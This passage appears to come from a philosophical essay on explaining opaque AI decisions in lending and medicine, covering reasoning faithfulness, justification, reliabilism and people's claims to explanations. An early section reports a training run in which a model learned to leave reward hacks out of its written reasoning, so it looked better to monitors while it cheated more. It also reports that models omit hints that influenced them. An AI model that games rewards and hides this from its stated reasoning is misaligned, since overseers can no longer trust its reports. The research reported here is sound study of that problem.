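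Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers arranged the answers to sample questions in a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The hints influenced the models' answers but never appeared in their written reasoning. Newer models, which developers train specifically to reason at length, also omit hints. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Lie to Me* cites another study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study covered only three reasoning models and one kind of hint.

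Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* lists four that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. The researcher can ask for the answer without reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer is the same with filler, the model did not need the reasons it wrote. If inserting a mistake changes the answer, the answer depended at least partly on the reasoning.

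*Position* (2026) also describes a test much like a counterfactual explanation, in which the researcher changes the factors cited as decisive in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. Suppose a model refuses the applicant and gives her two missed payments as the deciding reason. The lender can run the same file again with no missed payments. If the model still refuses her, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

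*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. It also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps producing text long after its answer is settled. If the same pattern holds in lending, written reasons deserve the least trust in easy cases, where the model could have reached its answer without them.

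Training can also make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's written reasoning left out 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. The same passage reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%.

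In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and its tasks were not decisions about people. Still, a lender could plausibly make the same mistake. If it penalised a model for writing about applicants' postcodes, the model might stop mentioning postcodes in its reasons but still let them influence its decisions.

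### Is a justification better than an explanation?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how a system reached a decision may not show that the decision is right. Two philosophers argued in 2026 that a justification for the decision does everything people want from an account of the mechanism at least as well, so that account is unnecessary.

They first observe that algorithms rarely use the facts that make a decision correct. Algorithms instead use proxies, which are other facts that tend to accompany them. One American healthcare algorithm, for example, used patients' expected medical costs as a proxy for their medical need. Researchers could see how it calculated those costs, but they could not tell from this whether it was directing care to the people who needed it. In fact, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same expected costs.

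The philosophers then imagine a man named Dave with late-stage cancer. His doctor favours chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years. A decision-support system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. The system is right, because chemotherapy would ruin his enjoyment of food, and Dave comes from a culture in which shared meals matter so much that he would see little point in living without them. The doctor has overlooked this. The doctor would learn from a faithful explanation that ethnicity influenced the recommendation, and might reject good advice as a result. A justification would instead describe how chemotherapy would affect Dave's enjoyment of food and why that matters to him.

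The philosophers propose supplying justifications by adding a second model to the opaque one. This second model would write an argument for why each recommendation is correct, whether or not the argument matches how the first model reached it. The methods above, by contrast, all aim to report something true about the model they explain.

The philosophers are right that a verified fact about a case can outweigh a system's average accuracy. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. One might object that when they disagree, we should follow A because it is more reliable. The philosophers reply that this depends on what B's reasons are. In the loan case, B's reasons might include that one of the missed payments is under another person's name. Once an officer has confirmed this, A's 99% record across all cases is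 little reason to trust it on this one.

An officer has to act on the reasons that convince her, and some of those will be false. Suppose both systems give yes-or-no answers, make their errors independently and assess the same 1,000 applications. They will disagree on about 206, and A will be right in 198 of those and B in 8. Suppose also that B's reasons convince the officer in 90% of the disagreements where B is right and in 30% of those where it is wrong. If she follows B whenever she is convinced, she will correct about 7 of A's mistakes and overturn about 59 of its right answers. To break even, she would have to be convinced in fewer than 4% of the disagreements where B is wrong. The 90% and 30% are invented, but the imbalance between 198 and 8 follows from the two systems' reliability.

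The philosophers accept that persuasive but false reasons are a danger, but they offer three replies. First, people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one. Second, an argument for a wrong answer must go wrong somewhere, which gives an expert a chance to notice. Third, an organisation can look for a system that is both highly reliable and able to give reasons. The third reply is the most convincing, since it removes the need to choose between A and B. The second is weaker than it looks, because the argument itself may not reveal the mistake. For example, "She has missed two payments, people who miss two payments often default, so refuse her" contains no visible flaw, and an officer would have to check the file to find one. Experiments can measure how often people catch such errors when they are given an explanation.

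Justifications can also conceal bias. In another of the philosophers' examples, a bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 because the score is below 720, but refuses similar White applicants only if they score below 660. Either cutoff would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal looks sound by itself. The philosophers agree that this is unjust and propose that auditors compare the stated reasons across many decisions. They point out that a bank with a transparent algorithm would also need regular audits. Their proposal therefore relies on process oversight to detect bias that the justifications conceal.

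It also relies on a person making the decision. The philosophers imagine a banker who refuses anyone with a score below 700, while the software advising her secretly uses a cutoff of 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant happens to score between 700 and 710, they consider her decisions fair, because she applied one standard to everybody. If one did score 705, she should notice that the recommendation broke her standard and overrule it. That is plausible for an attentive banker. But if the software refuses people automatically, or a clerk approves whatever it recommends, nobody has made the decision for the stated reasons. An applicant who suspects she was refused because of a banned factor then needs a faithful account of what produced her score, not just a good argument for refusing her.

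### The British regulator's six types of explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, uses "explanation" in a much broader sense. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* tells organisations to prepare two kinds. Process-based explanations show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system. Outcome-based explanations clarify the result of a particular decision. The guidance then lists six types of explanation and divides each into a process-based and an outcome-based part. For the refused loan, they might look like this:

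| Type | Process-based part | Outcome-based part |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender made sure it could interpret its model | The points for income and missed payments, and the cutoff |
| Responsibility | Who designed, approved and runs the system | Whom to ask for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | Where the training data came from and how the lender checked it | The records used for this applicant, and their sources |
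| Fairness | The lender's tests for bias and their results | How the lender treated similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How the lender measures and monitors accuracy | How uncertain this score is |
| Impact | How the lender assessed the system's effects on people | What the refusal means for her, and what might have changed it |

For an applicant whose record falsely shows two missed payments, an outcome-based data explanation may be the most useful kind. It would list the payments and name the credit bureau that reported them, so she would know what to dispute and with whom. Neither a counterfactual nor a Shapley attribution includes the source of a record.

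*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, recommends giving priority to rationale and responsibility explanations in most cases and choosing other types according to the setting. A hiring tool needs a fairness explanation because applicants will want to know whether it discriminated against them. A system that ranks patients in a critical care unit needs far more explanation than one that sorts complaints at a luxury retailer. The draft also asks organisations with "black box" models to use explanation tools that represent the system's behaviour accurately, which is in effect a faithfulness requirement. It describes good practice and is not a statutory code.

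It is doubtful whether a process-based explanation explains an output at all. The lender could send the same account of its staff, data checks and bias tests to every applicant, whether it approved or refused them. That account describes the lender's oversight but cannot show why this applicant scored 40 when someone else scored 70. The ICO comes close to accepting this point for one of its six types of explanation, the responsibility explanation, which it calls "in a strict sense, entirely process-based". Calling such an account an explanation carries a practical risk, because a lender could send the applicant two pages about its governance and never mention her second missed payment.

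The ICO includes process because it regards the main aim of an explanation as justifying the result to the person affected, and evidence that the lender tested its model carefully is some evidence that the result is right. This justification is partial because it rests on the system's general reliability. How much it supports the decision to refuse the applicant depends on how closely her case resembles the test cases, and the lender may never have tested its model on files that contain a stranger's missed payment.

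Some facts about the process explain individual outputs. If the lender raised its cutoff from 40 to 50 last month, that change is why an applicant who scores 40 is now refused. If the credit bureau matches records to people by name alone, that may be how someone else's missed payment got into her file. In both cases, a different choice about the process would have changed her result.

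## The argument that a reliable, well-checked process is enough

Evidence that a lender tested its model carefully gives some support to each loan refusal. Several philosophers argue that such evidence can be all the support an output needs. They make this argument mostly about medicine, but it applies just as well to a credit score.

### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

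1. A person is justified in relying on an output if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can establish that a process is reliable without explaining its outputs.
3. So a person can be justified in relying on an output that nobody has explained.

The first premise comes from reliabilism, a theory associated with the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. For example, someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about retinas.

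Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the medical form of this position the Validation View. On this view, a doctor may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. The rival Explanation View also requires the doctor to have an explanation of why the system produced that output, so it rules out using a well-tested system that nobody can explain.

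"Relying" on an output can mean believing it or acting on it. The first premise is much more plausible for believing.

### London, Krishnan and computational reliabilism

The ethicist Alex London defended this position in 2019 by pointing to medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In a passage quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, London argues that opaque decisions are "commonplace in medicine", and that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. London therefore wants developers to prove that a system is accurate before they worry about explaining it, according to *Diffused responsibility*. Evidence-based medicine similarly puts randomised trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and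 reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom, as *Epistemic authority and medical AI* describes.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. A prima facie obligation holds unless something weightier overrides it.

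In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that there are often other ways to achieve what people want from interpretable systems, such as justifying outputs, detecting discrimination, or settling disagreements between a system and a human expert. For example, a good track record can justify an output, and a study of the training data and results can reveal discrimination. An organisation that has these other tools may therefore not need interpretability.

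The most detailed version of this argument is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine an opaque system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

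A run of good results does not establish that a system is reliable, since an unreliable one can be lucky. Suppose two systems have each got their last five doses right, but one is right 99% of the time and the other only half the time. The less reliable system had a 1-in-32 chance of getting all five right, and it is much more likely to get the next dose wrong. Staff therefore need evidence about how each system works in general, beyond its recent results.

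Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would give better support. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe that it represents the first correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to untested explanations, but it is weaker against a counterfactual, which a lender can confirm by changing one input and running the model again. Durán and Jongsma still suggest adding transparency to the evidence for reliability. They even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

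### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. Developers can verify a program against known solutions and validate it against real-world data. They can run robustness analyses to check whether a result reflects the thing they are modelling or only a quirk of the model. They can also draw on the history of methods that have succeeded or failed, and on expert knowledge.

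Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, now groups such "reliability indicators" into three types. For the imaginary lender, they might involve this work:

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Work for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, validation, data handling, maintenance | Compare predictions with actual repayments and retest after every update |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and fit with established theories and concepts | Ask credit specialists whether each input bears on repayment |
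| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing and replication by wider communities | Let outsiders test the results, and respond to what they find |

The second type is there because accuracy can mislead. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán treats this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, although the measure is not strictly a percentage of correct answers. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to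 established knowledge about crime.

That verdict is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network classified new faces correctly 95% of the time, it would meet the definition. Durán can reply that one collection of photographs gives little reason to expect such accuracy on new faces. But then the objection is that the network's accuracy is unproven, and knowledge of criminology helps mainly by giving reasons to doubt it.

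Every indicator depends on people doing something. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes a list of such tasks, among them training users, recording overrides, tracking performance after deployment, reporting incidents, controlling updates and auditing error rates for different groups. These are all part of process oversight. A lender that validated its model three years ago and has retrained it twice since cannot use the old results to show that its current outputs come from a reliable process. Anyone who defends an opaque system on the grounds that it is reliable is therefore committed to process oversight for as long as the system is in use.

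Ferrario and colleagues also argue that when a doctor uses a system's advice to reach her own verdict, the patient is justified in accepting that verdict only if the doctor and the system together form a reliable process. An accurate model does not guarantee this, because the doctor may reject its right answers and accept its wrong ones. They cite an analysis of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI often did better than people alone but on average did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

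### The comparison with trusting an expert

Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they rarely understand, and few people could check an engineer's calculations before crossing a bridge. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that this kind of trust can guide the use of opaque AI. Ross starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's account, in which laypeople should defer to an expert when they have not done the reasoning themselves, could not do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence.

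Ross's versions of these conditions for AI are demanding. Neither people nor transparent models can have already done the task on the scale intended for the opaque model, and it must be impractical for any transparent model to do it. People must also be unable to explain the opaque model in the time available, not merely unwilling to make the effort. Ross accepts that many current uses may not meet these conditions. The imaginary lender would not meet them if its simple formula predicted repayment as well as an opaque model did.

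The comparison also depends on institutions. A patient can trust a doctor she knows nothing about because a medical board has licensed him and can revoke his licence. She can also ask other doctors, and if most of them independently agree, she has some evidence that they are right. Ross looks for substitutes for both safeguards.

For certification, Ross points to the technical standards bodies IEEE, ISO and IEC, and to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation, which has since become law. But human institutions earned their authority over a long history, and Ross admits that nobody yet knows which methods of certifying AI will prove trustworthy. One tentative suggestion is to measure an AI system's history in epochs instead of years. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a thousand epochs may mean that a model has been trained on the same examples a thousand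 times, which is a poor substitute for experience with a thousand new patients.

Instead of a second opinion, Ross proposes building several opaque models with different designs and training data, and checking whether they agree. Agreement would be good evidence if the models' errors were independent. Two independent models that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if three lenders' models all use the same credit report, which wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment, they may all refuse the applicant, and their agreement would not show whether the report is accurate.

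Writers also disagree about what people trust in an expert. Ross thinks they trust the expert's expertise and certification, not her moral goodness. Hardwig later put more weight on character. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* quotes his view that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) accepts that human expertise is opaque, but argues that in clinical diagnosis a colleague's opacity differs from a model's, partly because a colleague can be questioned and held accountable. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly how she recognised a tumour, but a colleague can ask her to look again, tell her about an earlier operation, or hold her to account for a careless report.

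These differences weaken the analogy but do not defeat it. Deferring to experts such as doctors is reasonable in large part because, outside any single consultation, other people examine them, investigate complaints and suspend the incompetent. An opaque system needs similar oversight from people with the power to withdraw it.

### Can tests establish reliability without reasons?

The second premise is easiest to accept when the correct answer soon becomes known. A hospital can compare a system's readings of scans with later biopsies and count the errors without knowing how the system reached its conclusions.

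However, results from one place may not carry over to another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a reply to London which argues that a model's performance can drop sharply even at another hospital in the same city, because the patients or the data differ, whereas people often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will hold elsewhere. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, but it showed that success in America did not establish its reliability elsewhere. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. The second premise therefore requires each hospital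 to test the algorithm on its own patients.

The imaginary lender has a harder problem because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, only whether approved applicants do. It therefore cannot directly measure how many refusals were mistaken. To do so, it could lend to a random sample of applicants who score below 50 and see whether they repay, at the risk of losing money.

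A prediction can also be accurate in tests but dangerous to act on. In a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues, which Durán discusses, patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk. The hospital records supported this, because these patients had received more intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would take away the care that had kept their risk low. More tests on the same records would only have confirmed the prediction. The researchers noticed the problem because they had also trained a model whose rules people could read.

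This case shows that error rates can be insufficient, and that the people who test a system sometimes need to understand the model or how its data came about. It does not show that doctors need an explanation of every output, since one look at the general rule was enough. The second premise is true of explanations of single outputs, but it would be false if it said that nobody needs to understand anything about how the system works.

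### Which reliability figure applies to this person?

Even a well-tested system does not have one reliability figure that applies to everyone. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 97% of 900 common cases and 77% of 100 rare ones. That is 873 + 77 = 950 correct answers out of 1,000, or 95% overall. A patient whose case is rare might hear that the system is 95% reliable, when the figure for cases like hers is 77%.

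Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every person belongs to many groups, and a system may have a different error rate in each. The patient may also be over seventy and have another illness. People in narrower groups resemble her more closely, but there are fewer of them. If only ten of the test cases share these features and the system got six of them right, its true reliability for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

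The advice to follow the more reliable judge can change depending on which group of cases is considered. Suppose the doctor is right in 90% of both common and rare cases. Overall she is less reliable than the system, so she should apparently defer to it. But in rare cases she is more reliable, because the system is right only 77% of the time. If she follows the system in common cases and her own judgement in rare ones, she will be right 873 + 90 = 963 times, more often than either would be alone.

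Reliabilists can reply by pointing to the indicators that Ferrario and colleagues list. These include separate error rates for different groups, because good overall results can hide failures in a subgroup. They also include evidence that the process works under the intended conditions of use, measures of uncertainty, and rules for when not to use the system. With these in place, the doctor can learn, without an explanation of the system's output, that her patient belongs to a group for which it performs badly.

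This is a good answer for groups that someone has thought to test. It helps less with a patient who is unusual in a way nobody anticipated, or with an applicant whose file contains another person's missed payment. The right reference class for that applicant would be "applicants with a false record", but the officer does not know that she belongs in it.

Reliabilists can allow for this by treating reliability as a reason that other evidence may defeat. Muralidharan and Savulescu, who prefer justifications to explanations, similarly let a verified fact about a case outweigh average accuracy. But the officer has to find that fact first, through an explanation or a check of the file. The first premise should therefore say that a reliable process justifies relying on an output unless there is evidence that the case is an exception, and that the organisation has to give people a fair chance of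 finding such evidence.

### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma say that doctors need a justified belief in order to act, but that such a belief, even when it comes from a reliable system, is not enough to justify the decision. Their example is a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the predicted risk is high, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, because waiting could be fatal. Others will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and put safety first, yet reach different decisions.

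The same gap exists when an output is very likely to be true. Suppose a system reports that a lump is harmless, and such reports are right 95% of the time. Suppose also that missing a cancer is 100 times as harmful as doing an unnecessary biopsy. If an unnecessary biopsy does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm of skipping the biopsy is 5% × 100 = 5 units. The doctor should do the biopsy even if she is justified in believing that the lump is harmless.

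In their commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept the distinction between believing and acting, but note that it is not always clear-cut in medicine. For example, the designers of a system that returns "high risk" instead of a number had to choose where high risk begins, and so how many false alarms to accept for each case the system catches. A doctor who takes the label as a fact adopts that choice without realizing it.

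Holm argues that some decisions require an explanation because doctor and patient should make them together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends removing both breasts of a patient with cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and describe the side effects, but can't explain why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm accepts that the doctor may have good reason to think the system is right. But unless the patient knows the reasons for the ranking, she can't weigh them against what matters to her.

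In such cases, Durán and Jongsma think a doctor must be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm. A system can help by ranking several suitable treatments instead of naming only one, and the doctor or the system can add the risks of each. This would give the patient a real choice, but it would not tell her whether the system recommended the operation because of something specific to her tumour, which could matter a great deal if she is hesitating between two options. Holm's objection still applies unless general medical knowledge supplies the missing reason.

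They also reject the claim that nobody can be responsible for a decision based on an opaque system. Doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and remain responsible for the results. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an MRI scanner gives the radiologist an image that she interprets herself, whereas a diagnostic system may give her the conclusion.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reply that some commentators had mistaken computational reliabilism for a fixed, universal procedure. They say that the list of indicators is open and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. They are willing, for instance, to add measures of a system's uncertainty, which the commentator Grote had raised. They agree that doctors need not become programmers, but say a doctor should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable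 and should understand the input data and its quality. The loan officer who confirms a refusal without looking at the file would fall short of this standard. Requiring more of the people who use the system strengthens the argument, but it also makes the position less distinctive, because a doctor may sometimes need to know the reasons for an output to judge whether it is reasonable.

### Can a doctor know what an opaque system tells her?

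Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opacity can deprive a doctor of knowledge even when the output is true and the system is reliable. They consider an opaque system that predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. Such systems can malfunction, the doctor has no way to check this prediction, and a mistake could do great harm. They conclude that if the doctor's belief in the prediction is true, it is true by a kind of luck that is incompatible with knowledge.

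This relies on the idea that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Suppose a software fault occasionally makes the system show the previous patient's result. When the system works properly, the doctor sees the right prediction and believes it. But his screen would look just as normal if the fault occurred, and he would believe the wrong prediction. Schmidt and colleagues use their own version of the condition, Safety*, which depends on what could easily be false from the doctor's perspective. Under Safety*, evidence that the system is generally reliable is not enough for knowledge.

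A committed reliabilist will object to judging safety from the doctor's perspective. If the fault occurs once in a million cases, the belief could not easily have been false, whether or not the doctor can rule the fault out. The argument may also set too strict a standard for knowledge. A doctor who reads a blood test usually can't tell whether the laboratory mixed up two samples, yet we ordinarily say that she knows the result. If she does, a doctor doesn't always have to be able to rule out such faults herself in order to know.

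Even if the argument succeeds, an explanation is only one possible remedy. The doctor lacks a way to detect that something has gone wrong in this case. An alarm that compares the name on the scan with the name on the file would catch the mixed-up result without explaining anything. An explanation might also reveal the error if it cited a tumour of the wrong size, but might not if it cited only the patient's age. Schmidt and colleagues give a good reason to provide some way of detecting such errors when the stakes are high, which requires more than evidence about average performance.

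### Where the argument holds

The argument works well for a system that decides which scans a radiologist should read first. The hospital soon learns which patients had urgent conditions, it can measure errors separately for different groups, and a radiologist will read every scan. A delay can still be dangerous, so someone has to watch for urgent cases that end up at the back of the queue. If the hospital does this properly, explaining each scan's place in the queue would add little.

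The argument also applies to some decisions with grave consequences. If a well-tested system recognises a stroke more accurately than the available doctors and every minute counts, refusing to use it because it is opaque could lead to deaths. Ross's test allows for this because it depends on whether a transparent process could do the task equally well, and whether the benefits outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone.

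Reliability alone is not enough when the organisation can't find out how often the system is wrong, as with a lender that never checks whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It is also not enough when a patient is unlike those the system was tested on, or when the choice between treatments depends on what she values. In some of these cases, better data or a second examination would help more than an explanation.

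The premises also concern only the person who relies on the output. They can show that a loan officer is justified in trusting a score of 40, but not whether the applicant has a right to know why she got it.

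## Whether decision subjects are owed an explanation

The lender might wrong the applicant by refusing to tell her why she scored 40, even if it has tested its formula thoroughly and has every reason to trust it. Philosophers who think so appeal to her ability to act on her own behalf, her autonomy, the conditions for legitimate power, or the consideration a decision-maker should give her. Some of these grounds call for information about her own case, while published rules would satisfy others.

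### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system for identifying poorly performing teachers. The model behind it was complex and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation because they have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. For example, a loan applicant may plan how to qualify, or dispute a refusal to get a mistake corrected. Planning is of little use if she can't correct mistakes, because she has little reason to spend years building a good credit record if a stranger's missed payment can permanently spoil it. For Vredenburgh, self-advocacy also includes having a say in what the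 rules are.

On this account, an interest supports a right only if it is weighty, widely shared and under threat. The right must also protect that interest better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh applies the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. The argument plausibly covers lenders, and it covers bureaucracies whether or not they use software.

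The claim most open to dispute is that people need explanations even when other evidence might be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied unsuccessfully for several low-skill jobs. Every application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. No employer explained its decision, but his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people have no lawyer in the family and would not have seen what the evidence meant, so they need a "normative explanation", which gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. A job applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her may not know what to object to. If she also learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, she can challenge that assumption,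 which may well be false.

To help people plan, Vredenburgh asks for general explanations, such as what tends to make people repay their loans, rather than the history of one output. Decision-makers would supply the high-level rules, and experts would help people use them, free of charge. Welfare claimants in Indiana once had caseworkers who gave this kind of help. After the state began automating its system, a state senator complained that people received notices reading "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which form or signature was missing.

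Published rules can be enough to correct a mistake. Australia's Robodebt system spread each person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without a detailed explanation of their own case.

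The fault in Robodebt was in the rule, whereas the loan applicant's problem is an error in her file. To find it, she needs the list of payments the lender used. If she also has the formula, she can work out her score herself. If the model is opaque, she can still check every entry, but she won't know which ones affected her score. Correcting this kind of error therefore takes information about the individual case, though not necessarily an explanation of the output.

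### Knowing how to shape one's life

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines GOV-1, an opaque system that selects people for government jobs from a questionnaire. No other method, human or automated, picks better candidates. The public trusts it, rejected applicants can ask for a review that does not use AI, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to aim for higher grades, go abroad on an exchange or keep her role in the student union. She also can't sensibly balance that effort against friends, family or learning the sitar.

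Vaassen concludes that even an opaque system that is reliable, fair and open to appeal can undermine people's autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. More testing would not answer this complaint, because in the example GOV-1 already works as well as any system could.

Not knowing the criteria may not take away anyone's autonomy. People run their own lives without knowing how most employers will judge them, and this student can still choose another career. The argument is more convincing as a matter of degree, since ignorance does more damage when a decision is important and alternatives are few. Information can also be useful when it concerns something nobody can change. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of someone who cannot get health insurance because of an existing illness. If she knows the reason,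 she can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

An explanation of a single rejection would come too late for the student, who needs to know which qualifications make a difference before she chooses her courses. Vaassen therefore asks for robust patterns that connect inputs to results. Researchers can often look for these by comparing inputs with results, without examining the model's inner workings. It is worth knowing that almost everyone needs a degree, but not that a certain kind of Twitter handle improves one small group's chances by 0.02%. Published aims and error rates would not help the student, since GOV-1 could have excellent error rates and she still would not know which qualifications matter.

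Vaassen accepts that publishing the patterns has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students may join only to get a job, and membership may stop being a sign of skill. If it favours graduates of expensive private universities, the information mainly helps people who can afford them.

### Making power answerable to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2024) mainly asks what the powerful owe to the political community. Good decisions are usually not enough to make power permissible. Whoever exercises power must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to exercise it, which Lazar traces to authorisation by the people. Lazar argues that both conditions depend on publicity, meaning the public must be able to find out whether the powerful meet them. The powerful must therefore be able to explain how they decide.

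Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a piece of litter but cannot prove he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. A critic could say instead that they have authority but cannot prove it. Even then, the public would need explanations to find out who was abusing power, so Lazar's practical conclusion would still largely hold.

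Since the duty is mainly to the community, officials need not send an explanation with every decision, but they should be able to provide one when asked. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules a system applies, what data it uses, who authorised it, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse its results. Public knowledge of the rules and aims meets much of this demand. Error rates alone do not, because a system could usually be right while applying a rule that nobody had the authority to adopt.

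Lazar accepts that a patient may reasonably prefer a more effective treatment to one that doctors can explain. But hospitals can measure results in trials, and patients often have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests match their own. People often lack these assurances when an agency or company uses a computer system to exercise power over them.

Lazar's argument supports a loan applicant's claim to an explanation less strongly than that of someone seeking a public benefit. Lazar distinguishes power exercised in the public's name, on its behalf, and merely with its permission. A welfare agency acts in the public's name, an online platform that enforces copyright law acts on the public's behalf, and an ordinary company in a market acts with the public's permission. Such a company must still show that it has permission to do what it does, but Lazar leaves open whether the standards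 of procedural legitimacy apply to it.

### Giving a person due consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" towards the people they decide about. These duties are epistemic, concerning what decision-makers know and believe, and practical, concerning what they do. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that automated decision-making sometimes violates these duties, and that this is a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

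A duty of this kind could explain why an applicant might feel wronged even by a correct refusal. An officer who refuses her because of a score, without knowing what it is based on, may never have considered her circumstances. It is hard to say whether anyone has to consider her personally. The lender could say that it considered applicants like her when it chose the inputs and tested the formula, and that a tired officer reading her file would do worse. This answer is fair for a typical applicant but weaker for someone whose situation the designers didn't foresee.

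The duty applies before the decision, so a lender that ignored the applicant's case cannot make up for it with a good letter afterwards. An officer who understood her case and weighed it properly could satisfy the duty without telling her anything. Published rules and error rates would not show that he had done so. An explanation of the output may therefore matter more to the officer than to the applicant, although she could use one to check whether he had considered the right things.

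### The comparison with human deciders

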